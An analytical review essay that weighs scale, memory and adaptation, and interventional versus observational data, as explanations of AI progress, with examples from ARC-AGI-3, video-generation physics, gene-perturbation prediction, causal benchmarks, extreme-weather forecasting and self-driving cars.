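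OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. The official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, enough for at most 42 full grids. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The public games are easier than the private ones, so the 38.3% can't be compared with Opus 5's 30.2%, although The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, compares them.

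Memory seems to matter more than the amount of reasoning. On the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. On the standard set-up, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort, 17.5% at low effort, and 35.2% with reasoning switched off. I suspect it scored higher with reasoning off than at low effort because a model that can't reason privately reasons in its visible reply instead, which the standard set-up keeps.

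So adaptation during use accounts for a large part of the result, as expected in a game with unstated rules. The model presses a key and records what happens. Astra kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand it invented for the game.

Other teams have built this process into the software. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had existing models write each game's mechanism as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. With no change to its parameters, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% using the official software. The total is somewhat inflated because when a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result.

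Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of relying on scale, writes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that Astra's symbolic notes vindicate his years of arguing that AI needs symbolic world models. He adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is. An advocate of general-purpose learning could point out that nobody designed Astra's notation. The explicit structure is in what the model writes, which is little evidence about whether designers need to build such structure into the network.

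### Whether the games are still unfamiliar

The foundation keeps the private games secret, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them, but developers can still train on games of the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could have done this with the two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles on coloured grids. They could have had a model invent puzzles in the same format, checked the solutions automatically, trained on the successful reasoning, and repeated the process until millions of examples covered the space of possible puzzles. As evidence, the paper cites a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt contained grids of numbers and never mentioned colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching the benchmark's colour code.

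With targeted training, even a small model can do well on a known format. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the second of the static benchmarks. Reflection's general-purpose model Beam 1.0 scored 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's list. The two scores may come from different puzzles, but scale explains little of the smaller model's result.

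Evaluators disagree about whether Opus 5 generalises to unfamiliar tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. ARC Prize attributed the model's improvement on that benchmark to better reasoning, but Guanghan Ning found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 on Witness, his private benchmark of interactive puzzles. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have learned them in training. It scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

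Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, though far less. So I think the most likely explanation is a mixture of broad improvement and improvement specific to this type of game.

Gains from tuning the software around a model can be just as narrow. Researchers at Duke University designed such software, called a harness, for three public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game outside those three but stayed at 0% on another game.

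### How much to credit to scale

Model size probably matters. In ARC Prize's list, Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 2.82% in October, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, while the largest models scored far higher. The list doesn't include the set-up for each score, and smaller models may also get less elaborate training, so the gap is the most that size could explain.

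The scoring rule could also make a modest improvement look dramatic. A model that needs four times as many actions as the baseline scores about 6% on a level, while one that matches the baseline scores 100%. ARC Prize observed in Astra's results that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Steady progress in understanding, from scale or anything else, could therefore cause a sudden rise in scores.

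However, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026, models with only pre-training still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest and easiest of the three benchmarks. This result is the closest we have to a test of scale alone. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to combined work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

The best results do not need the largest models either. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed an open model with 176 billion parameters to run on a single graphics card. His agents tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. They scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition without training on the test games. One submission did use parameters from additional reinforcement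 learning, and Frieder credits the result to a combination of many choices.

I think larger and better pre-trained models were probably necessary for the rise, since the same harness does little for a model that can't make a sensible guess. But no published comparison varies scale while holding the rest fixed, so nobody outside the companies can measure how much of the rise came from scale. The effect of memory, which can be measured, is large.

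### An experiment that separates the explanations

The CLIP studies suggest that a better approach is to remove the suspected cause and retrain the model. For ARC-AGI-3, a developer could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the training data include games of this type, then test both on new private games, with and without memory between levels.

| Change | If the model generalises better | If the games had become familiar | If it adapts during use |
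|---|---|---|---|
| Leave similar games out of training | Small fall | Large fall | Small fall |
| Clear the memory after each level | Small fall | Small fall | Large fall |
| Use mechanics found in no earlier game | Small fall | Large fall | Small fall, after more exploring |

The explanations can also combine. Practice on similar games might mainly teach a model how to explore. Leaving those games out would then also shrink the benefit of memory, which would only show up if models were tested in all four combinations, with and without practice and with and without memory. The new mechanics would have to be about as hard for people as the old ones, because otherwise a fall in scores could just mean that the games were harder. Changing how the games are presented separately from their rules would also help. *DiG-bench* (2026) does something similar by rewriting the logic of five public games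 as short strings of text, which removes most of the visual reasoning.

Changing the rules partway through would also bring the games closer to the shifts that matter in other settings. ARC Prize acknowledges that the mechanics are deterministic and closed-ended, whereas the rules in a hospital or a market can change without notice. Halfway through a game, the designers could silently swap the keys for left and right. A model that adapts well should adjust within a few moves. Counting those moves would measure how long it keeps using the old rule.

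To measure the effect of scale, the developer would repeat all this with models of several sizes, trained by the same recipe, and plot each model's score on games with new mechanics against its score on familiar games. If the larger models scored higher on both but stayed on the line fitted to the small models, scale would be improving general competence. If they scored above that line, provided similar games had been left out of training, scale would be producing robustness that scores on familiar games don't predict.

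## Whether generative models predict the effects of interventions

Most of the tests described so far measured how well models performed on unfamiliar data. Researchers can grade a prediction about an intervention only if they know the right answer, as they do for simulated physics, laboratory experiments on cells, and word problems that state the causal structure.

A correct answer may also be a recalled one, and people often need to know the effect of something nobody has tried.

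### Asking a video model for different gravity

Many video generators accept a first frame and a written description, so a user can request a scene with the Moon's gravity. For *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built household scenes in a physics simulator, such as a book sliding into a can, and changed gravity, friction or starting speed one at a time. They gave ten video models the first frame and the physical values, then measured which values the generated motion followed.

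The researchers estimated gravity in a generated video by replaying the scene in the simulator with many values of gravity and keeping the one that matched best. They had to hold everything else fixed because an object sliding on a level surface slows at a rate of μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity, so doubling gravity and halving friction produces the same video. On physically correct videos, the procedure's typical error was 3.6% for gravity, 1.4% for friction and 1.1% for speed.

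The lowest errors among the ten models were 73.5%, 68.7% and 53.5%. The gravity in the prompt had almost no relation to the gravity in the video. Within scenes, the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.13 to +0.16 across the models, compared with +0.77 for correct videos. MiniMax-H3 had the lowest gravity error, yet in one video that was supposed to show the Moon's gravity of 1.6 m/s², objects fell as if gravity were 11.8 m/s², more than Earth's.

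Li and colleagues also tested 51 pairs of conditions on either side of a tipping point. In one pair, a book knocks a can onto a shelf only at the higher speed. A model that ignores the change gets none of the pairs right, and one that guesses each outcome at random gets about a quarter right. The best model got 42% of the pairs that could be judged right, and most of the others did far worse. The prompts described the expected outcome, which inflated these scores. With prompts that didn't, the models scored between 0% and 12%, which suggests that they usually produced the same outcome under both conditions.

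A correct outcome is also weak evidence of correct physics. Li and colleagues assessed both the outcome and the error in gravity for 2,385 gravity tests, and in 929 of them the outcome was right despite a large error in gravity.

### What the models follow instead

In some older models, the physics seems to come from the random seed, which sets the noise a video starts from. In *PHYSWEEP*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prompted CogVideoX for videos of a flying disc under five gravities between 5 and 15 m/s². The measured gravity was about 11.4 with one seed and about 7.1 with another, whichever gravity they requested. The average of the two is about 9.3, close to Earth's gravity, although neither seed produced that value. The video models in Kang and colleagues' experiments copied similar training examples, whereas CogVideoX's default gravity depended on the seed.

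Some of the evidence is limited. Khanbayov and Kurban tested three models on six physical quantities, but only five of the 18 combinations gave enough usable videos to estimate how the motion responded to the request. They could show that the response was practically zero in only one of those five. The scenes were also very plain, so they were probably unlike the models' training videos.

Failure to read physical values in a prompt can't fully explain why video models generate the wrong motion. Khanbayov and Kurban tested one model, DynamiCrafter, by supplying two frames whose positions implied the gravity. Every usable video of the flying disc had a gravity close to zero. The benchmark *Apple-π* (2026) prints the physical quantities in the first frame. One video model scored 0.92 out of 1 for reproducing the printed quantities but only 0.20 for generating the motion they imply. The high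 score doesn't show that the model understood the quantities, because it may only have copied pixels.

### Whether larger video models do better

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoided measuring gravity in absolute units. They put two objects in a scene that differed in one respect, such as two blocks of different mass on identical ramps. Both blocks should reach the bottom together, whatever the camera angle or frame rate. For most of the relations, the score is

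S = 1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|),

where a and b are two quantities that should be equal. If one block takes two seconds and the other three, the score is 0.8. Six video generators averaged between 0.15 and 0.42 over eight phenomena, although all scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues conclude that a larger network does not improve physical consistency. Their own averages are more favourable to scale. The score rose from 0.148 to 0.199 between the Cosmos models with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters, and it doubled between two sizes of Wan2.2. Some phenomena did get worse, including collisions that test momentum, where the scores of both families fell almost to zero. *PhysResponse* tested the same two sizes of Wan2.2:

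| Test | Wan2.2, 5 billion | Wan2.2, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| *Principia*, average score (higher is better) | 0.205 | 0.419 |
| *PhysResponse*, both outcomes of a pair correct | 8.3% | 42.1% |
| *PhysResponse*, error in gravity | 94.9% | 88.9% |
| *PhysResponse*, error in friction | 130.3% | 74.9% |
| *PhysResponse*, error in speed | 85.8% | 78.4% |

The larger model does better on every row, but it barely improves on gravity and speed. The two models also differ in design, so size may not explain all of the improvement. Two points per family are too few for a scaling curve. The 14-billion-parameter model still misses the requested gravity by almost 90%, so further scaling would have to correct a large error.

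### Training on controlled videos

Li and colleagues then rendered 72,000 videos of 20 types of interaction under many combinations of gravity, friction and speed, and fine-tuned the smaller Wan model on videos from 16 of the types. On the four types left out of training, the error in gravity fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, depending on the version, and the error in speed fell from 93% to between 13% and 16%.

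This is an improvement on new interactions, but the held-out types used familiar objects and ranges of values, so it is evidence of combinatorial generalisation rather than extrapolation. The result comes from 20 test cases. Outcomes improved less than the physical values. The share of pairs with both outcomes correct rose from zero to about 15% with standard prompts. With detailed prompts, it rose from 8.3% to 10.2% in one version and fell to 4.8% in the other.

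It is unclear which feature of the new videos helped. Before fine-tuning, objects in the model's videos covered 6% of the correct distance on average, and afterwards they covered 59–72%. Simulated videos of moving objects might have increased the distance even if gravity had been the same in all of them. The fine-tuned versions also had an extra component for encoding numbers, although versions without it had already reduced the error in gravity.

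Researchers could separate these effects by training three copies of a model on equally many videos from the same simulator. The first copy's videos would all use Earth's gravity. The second's would vary gravity without giving the values, and the third's would vary gravity and state the correct values in the prompts. If only the third copy produced the requested gravity in new kinds of scene, the benefit would come from labelled interventions. Researchers could then train the other two on ten or a hundred times as many videos to test whether more observation without labels can match that result.

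### Turning genes up and down

Cell biology has interventional data on a much larger scale. A laboratory can use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to turn a chosen gene up or down, then measure the activity of thousands of other genes in each cell by sequencing its RNA. Developers have trained foundation models (general-purpose models that users adapt to particular tasks) on data from tens of millions of cells. According to *CytoWave* (2026), developers typically pretrain such models on unperturbed cells and add data on genetic changes only afterwards. The pretraining data are then observational, and the test is whether pretraining on them helps predict the results of experiments.

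Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with very simple predictors. Their first dataset came from leukaemia cells in which researchers had turned up 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single changes and half the pairs, then had to predict the other half. The simple predictor just added the separate effects:

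ŷ(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(no change),

where each y lists the activity of every measured gene on a logarithmic scale. If turning up gene A raises a third gene by 1 and turning up gene B raises it by 0.5, the prediction for both together is a rise of 1.5. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula.

The formula is hard to beat because genes in this dataset mostly act additively. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 clear departures from additivity among 124,000 measurements, or about 4%. Predicting those departures would be evidence that a model had learned how genes work together, but none of the models found them better than a baseline that always predicts no change. The models were particularly bad at predicting synergy, where two changes together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

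The additive formula needs an experiment on each gene, so it can't predict the effect of changing a gene for the first time. For this, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used two other baselines. One always predicts the average result of the training experiments. The other is a linear model,

Y ≈ G·W·Pᵀ + b,

where each row of G is a short numerical description of a measured gene, each row of P describes a perturbed gene, b is the average result, and W is a small table of fitted weights. No deep learning model consistently beat either baseline.

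Using the same linear model throughout also allowed a comparison of data sources. Gene descriptions taken from models pretrained on large cell collections were only slightly more useful than random ones. Descriptions based on perturbation experiments in a different cell line gave better predictions than every other method. This favours interventional data, but a gene can be described this way only if somebody has already perturbed it in the other cell line. The method therefore carries a known effect over to new cells, which is easier than predicting the effect of a perturbation that nobody has tried.

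### The argument about metrics

In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues attribute such results largely to how researchers measure error. Most genes barely respond to a given change, so a prediction that ignores which gene was changed can still have a low average error. Miller and colleagues tested how well 13 metrics separated deliberately uninformative predictions from good ones on 14 datasets. On the metrics that did this well, deep learning models beat the average, the no-change prediction and the linear model, and sometimes the additive formula too. *Diversity by Design* (2025) also measures error differently, giving more weight to biologically relevant genes, and finds that training on this weighted error improves the models.

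Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had already tried several metrics and sets of genes on the double perturbations and got the same overall result. In a later talk, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) pointed out that scoring only the most affected genes leaves out all the negative examples, so a model isn't penalised for predicting changes in genes that stay the same. Perturbed cells also tend to differ from untouched ones in similar ways whichever gene the experimenter changed, so a model can score well on correlation by predicting that common difference. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as three established models across ten datasets.

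The criticism rebuts the claim that deep models learn nothing about specific genes. It gives weaker support to the claim that they can replace experiments, since beating an uninformative baseline is a low bar and they beat the additive formula only in some cases. *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes* reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of test, using the models' predictions to reconstruct which genes influence which. Three older models did no better than a linear regression trained only on unperturbed cells. STATE, a 2025 model, did clearly better, with an F1 score of 0.462, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

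### Larger perturbation datasets

More recent results are better. Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, evaluated more than 600 models. They too found little benefit from foundation models on the leukaemia dataset, but on a larger one, covering about 2,000 genes in each of four cell lines, some models were much better than the baselines. They mostly used a very simple predictor, which estimates the effect of reducing the activity of a new gene by averaging the known effects for the genes with the most similar descriptions. In one cell line, the predictor with the best descriptions closed 77% of the gap between the average prediction and the limit set by experimental error. A model that combined many kinds of description reached the limit in two of the four lines.

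The ten best sources of descriptions all drew on existing biological knowledge, such as networks of interacting proteins, records of gene function and written summaries. Models pretrained on cells did worse, though larger versions of one of them beat smaller ones. More observational data and more parameters therefore helped somewhat, but less than published knowledge did. Some of that knowledge comes from earlier experiments, so the "new" perturbations may be less new than they seem. Results were much worse for drugs, where no description convincingly beat the simple baselines at predicting how much an unseen drug changes each gene's activity.

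Cole and colleagues also tested known perturbations in cell lines with little or no perturbation data. They replaced the gene descriptions with arbitrary labels, which carry no information beyond what the model learned from experiments on the same gene elsewhere. By most measures, performance hardly changed, so the model needed little information beyond those earlier experiments for this task.

The biggest attempt to scale up interventional data is Wang, Karimzadeh and colleagues' *X-Cell*, from the company Xaira Therapeutics. Its dataset contains 25.6 million perturbed cells, and its largest model has 4.9 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues report up to five times the performance of earlier models on measures such as the correlation between predicted and actual changes. On its project page, Xaira reports a correlation of 0.51 for held-out perturbations in stem cells, which corresponds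 to about a quarter of the variance. The company also reports that training loss follows a power law from 83 million to 4.9 billion parameters, but this does not show that predictions for new cell types improve at the same rate.

*X-Cell* doesn't show where the improvement comes from, because it changes several things at once. Xaira Therapeutics explains that, besides perturbation data, the model receives protein descriptions, interaction networks, text-based gene descriptions and records of how much different cells depend on each gene. The largest model beat all baselines on two cell types absent from its training data, after adapting to unlabelled data from those cells. Observations still help here, because they identify the cell type for the model.

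Linear methods remain competitive at transferring effects between cell lines. In *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026), a linear method called COMPASS beat GEARS, scGPT and STATE on unseen lines, though the comparison didn't include *X-Cell*. In *Virtual Cells Need Context, Not Just Scale* (2026), Dibaeinia, Babu and colleagues argue that the field mainly lacks data from varied biological contexts, and that more data from the same distribution will not make up for this.

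A clean comparison would train one copy of a network on untouched cells and another on the same number of perturbed cells, without any outside biological knowledge, and test both on genes that were not perturbed in the training data. Repeating this at several dataset sizes would show whether the copy trained on untouched cells catches up or levels off. It would also help to vary the number of perturbed genes while holding the total number of cells constant. *X-Cell*'s dataset has roughly 280 cells for each combination of gene and screen, and its headline results don't show whether 28 cells each for ten times as many combinations would have been better.

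### Causal questions in words

Language models can often state the right law without applying it. Thozhiyoor and colleagues also showed videos to four models that handle both text and images, and asked them to judge whether the motion obeyed the expected relation. The best model was right 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In both model families, the smaller model did better. For blocks sliding down ramps, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 50% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 84%. Both can surely explain that a block's mass makes no difference in this case, so the difficulty was probably in extracting the timing from the video or connecting it to the rule.

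Causal reasoning can also be tested with text alone. In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced CLadder, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions that describe a causal graph and some probabilities in words. Some of the stories use invented terms or contradict common sense, so a model can't rely on remembered facts. GPT-4 answered 62% correctly, or 70% with a prompt that guided it through the causal reasoning. In a companion benchmark, Corr2Cause, models had to decide which causal claims follow from a list of correlations, and they did little better than chance. Fine-tuned models did better, but failed again when the researchers changed the variable names or the wording.

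These scores are out of date, because calculating an effect from a given causal graph and probabilities is a mathematical exercise, and AI systems have since proved famous conjectures. A high score would also be weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of interventions in the real world, because the question supplies the graph. Leading models still had trouble in *CausalGame*, where hidden confounders were part of the problem.

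The shop records from earlier, in which sales were high in 90% of the weeks with advertising, can distinguish the abilities involved:

| What the model receives | What it has to do | Correct answer for forced advertising |
|---|---|---|
| A report of an experiment at these shops | Recall or read the result | Whatever the experiment found |
| The records and the graph of model C | Derive the effect | High sales in 50% of weeks |
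| The records alone | Recognise that they don't determine the effect | Between 45% and 95% |

A model that answers "90%" in the last row has treated a correlation as an effect, even if it does well on the other two rows. Changing the numbers and inventing new names for each test would prevent the model from relying on memorised answers.

To test predictions of real effects, researchers could use experiments that finished after a model's training data ended, and separate those that resemble published experiments from those that don't. Cole and colleagues found that text descriptions of genes were among the most useful inputs for predicting the effects of perturbations, but such text may already report what happened when somebody disabled a gene or a close relative of it. To measure how much models depend on these reports, a developcould train two language models on corpora that differ in only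 one way: one includes accounts of experiments in a particular field, and the other replaces them with descriptive text of equal length. If the model trained without the accounts did worse on new experiments and scaling up did not close the gap, observational text would be an inadequate substitute for records of interventions.

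## Whether more data covers rare events

If an event has probability p in each of N independent examples, the probability that it never appears is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np).

If an event has a small probability p, a dataset of 1/p independent examples has about a 37% chance of containing no instance of it. For an event with a probability of one in ten million, cutting that risk to 5% takes about 30 million examples, and collecting a hundred instances takes about a billion on average. The true requirement is higher because real examples are seldom independent. For example, a thousand video clips of the same flood add little to the first clip.

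A single event this rare hardly affects a model's average performance, but there may be many such events. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of unusual event, each with a probability of one in ten million. Together they make up 1% of all examples. After ten million examples, about 36,800 of the kinds are still unseen, and roughly one new example in 270 will belong to one of these unseen kinds.

Nobody can count the kinds they have not seen, but they can count those they have seen exactly once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good used this number, N₁, in an estimate that Good published in 1953:

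P(the next example is of an unseen kind) ≈ N₁/N.

The estimate N₁/N works because a kind with probability p adds p(1 − p)^N to the chance that the next example is new, and p(1 − p)^(N−1) to the expected value of N₁/N. These are almost equal when p is small. In the example above, about 36,800 kinds appear exactly once, and dividing by ten million gives the correct answer, 0.37%.

The benefit of more data depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. In this example, doubling the dataset cuts the unseen share from 0.37% to 0.14%. But suppose that kinds with a probability near one in ten million make up 1% of examples, those near one in a hundred million make up another 1%, and so on for several more factors of ten. Ten times as much data would then lower the unseen share by only about one percentage point.

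The Good–Turing estimate assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. It also depends on how people divide examples into kinds, since "a broken traffic light" could be one kind or a hundred. A model that has seen one example of a kind may still handle that kind badly.

### How performance grows with frequency

Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much a model's performance on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in training. They counted concepts in large collections of captioned images, then tested models on 17 classification datasets and on image retrieval and generation. "Zero-shot" means that a model performs a task without training examples for it, although its general training data may contain many relevant pictures.

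Performance on a concept rose roughly linearly as the concept's frequency in the training data rose exponentially. If going from 100 pictures of a bird species to 1,000 raised accuracy by ten points, the next ten points would take 10,000 pictures in total. If the species makes up a fixed share of the web, getting ten times as many pictures means collecting ten times as much of the web.

The result concerns models that are now old, and rare concepts may also be harder to recognise, such as similar species of bird. Later work found ways to weaken the dependence on concept frequency. Xin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that CLIP-style training is less affected by uneven frequencies than ordinary classification training, and that richer captions and larger datasets help. In the same year, Shubham Parashar and colleagues improved recognition of rare concepts by replacing an uncommon name in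 the prompt with a more common synonym, such as "ATM" for "cash machine", and by retrieving relevant training images. These methods make better use of existing examples but don't address events that have none.

### Taking the strongest storms out of the training data

Weather forecasting is a much cleaner test because researchers have decades of global records and can compare AI forecasts with the weather that followed and with simulations based on the equations of the atmosphere. Most AI weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

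Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, retrained the weather model FourCastNet after removing every sample from 1979 to 2015 that contained a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data. As a control, they trained other copies on a dataset of the same size that kept all the strong storms. They tested the copies on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, using 51 slightly different starting states for each storm.

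The control copies forecast the storms fairly well but tended to make them too weak. The copies trained without strong cyclones failed. Central pressure falls as a cyclone strengthens, and Category 5 storms in ERA5 have pressures below 970 hectopascals (hPa). The lowest tropical pressure left in these copies' training data was 988 hPa, and their forecasts barely went below 980. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than this limit, the model predicted that it would weaken. Similarly, the slow balls in Kang and colleagues' generated videos drifted back to speeds from the training data.

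All the versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well, so average scores did not reveal the failure. The training data still included pressures below 988 hPa from many storms outside the tropics, but those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from condensing moisture.

The model could generalise from strong cyclones in one ocean to strong cyclones in another, but not from weak cyclones to strong ones. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, the model forecast strengthening for every Category 5 storm in the affected ocean, and many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, it did about as well as a model trained on the full dataset.

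Even in the successful copies, winds within about 200 km of a storm's centre did not balance the pressure differences as they do in real cyclones. The copies trained without strong storms were not noticeably worse in this respect. Training on strong storms had therefore taught the model to forecast their intensity, but not this physical law.

### A record in Dubai

In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over an area 100 km across. The training data for the AI weather models GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and FuXi contained at most 33 mm for that area. Five days ahead, GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 mm, while FuXi predicted less than 33 mm.

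GraphCast may have learned to forecast the Dubai rainfall from similar storms elsewhere, even though the forecast looks like extrapolation. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) call this "translocation" in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. They found many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere that had brought as much rain or more. GraphCast's rainfall prediction for Dubai also drew on conditions across a large part of the globe, which makes translocation more plausible. Proving it would require retraining GraphCast without the similar storms, which was too expensive. GraphCast also underestimated the heaviest storms in the hemisphere, for which there were few stronger examples anywhere.

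A local record is not necessarily a new kind of event, because a rainfall total that is unprecedented in a desert can be ordinary in Florida.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three AI models on every local record for heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020, using 1979–2017 as the baseline. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, counting each place and time separately. The AI models mostly beat HRES, the leading physics-based forecast from the European weather centre ECMWF, across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on records at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit.

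Two replies from October 2026 argue that much of this gap comes from comparing different kinds of forecast. The AI models in the test were deterministic, meaning that they give one forecast, and training on squared error makes that forecast an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 42°C and a 70% chance of reaching 36°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 37.8°C. If researchers look only at the days that reached 42°C, this forecast is always 4.2 degrees too low. HRES is a single simulation and can produce either value. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and also examined cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, broke the record, and HRES still did better.

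A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that together represent the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, against 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the AI models still gave better probabilities for records overall. The gap was smaller at weather stations: 62–63% of records were above the whole physics ensemble and 50–52% were above the AI ones.

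Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, examined more extreme events. For heat two days ahead, four AI ensembles had 18–34% less error than the physics ensemble at the old record, and 55–62% less at two standard deviations beyond it. Much of this gain came from avoiding false alarms, so it isn't clear evidence of successful extrapolation. The physics ensemble predicted the most extreme heat about eight times too often. On the few occasions when such heat did occur, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the physics ensemble's. For cold, the AI ensembles also did better when the extreme events occurred, and for wind the results were mixed.

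The choice of reference data affects all these results. Wessel and colleagues identified heat records in ERA5 and in ECMWF's operational data, and fewer than a third of the records in either dataset appeared in both. When they scored the forecasts against ERA5, the AI ensembles' advantage became inconsistent.

Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, still give physics-based models the advantage on record-breaking events. Their review covers 73 journal articles but leaves out the October studies. For heat, those studies make it hard to defend a general claim that AI fails beyond the record. They do not overturn the result of the FourCastNet experiment, because nobody removed similar events from the training data in those studies. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation,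 and suggest removal experiments as a next step.

AI models seem to do best on the parts of a rare event that resemble common ones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for a cyclone's position than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN tended to underestimate the strongest winds. Ordinary large-scale winds largely determine a cyclone's path, while its peak strength depends on conditions near the centre that occur only in strong storms.

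### Driving in unusual situations

Self-driving cars meet many rare events because they drive so far. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), from the driverless taxi company Waymo, studies models that predict how road users will move and plan the car's own path. Larger models trained on more data predicted better and also drove better in closed-loop tests, where the model's choices affect what happens next. The best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. Such ratios usually compare exponents, so ten times as much data would call for a model about 32 times as large.

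These results are averages, and ordinary traffic dominates them. Waymo's safety record has a similar limitation. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and the company reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. That is strong evidence about injuries, which are frequent enough to count, but much weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers have about 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet no safer than average would have a 22% chance of driving 127 million miles without one.

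Waymo's cars have nevertheless failed in situations that human drivers usually manage. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some of them after Waymo had changed the software to prevent this. Waymo recalled the software that December. School buses are common, so a shortage of pictures of them can't explain the failures. An earlier case in Atlanta involved familiar elements in an unusual arrangement. A car pulled out of a driveway that a bus was partly blocking, and Waymo said the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign from there.

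On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. According to the company, its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies came too slowly. More recordings of individual cars at dark traffic lights would not have revealed this problem, because it arose from many cars sending requests at the same time.

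### Generating the missing events

When real data contains too few rare events, developers can try to simulate them. Waymo (2026) introduced a world model for this purpose, which generates camera images and readings from lidar, a laser-based distance sensor. It can produce scenes such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo built it on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* contrasts Waymo's model with simulators trained only on driving data. The model's ability to generate elephants therefore comes from Genie 3's broader training. The method resembles translocation, because something rare on the road is common in other videos.

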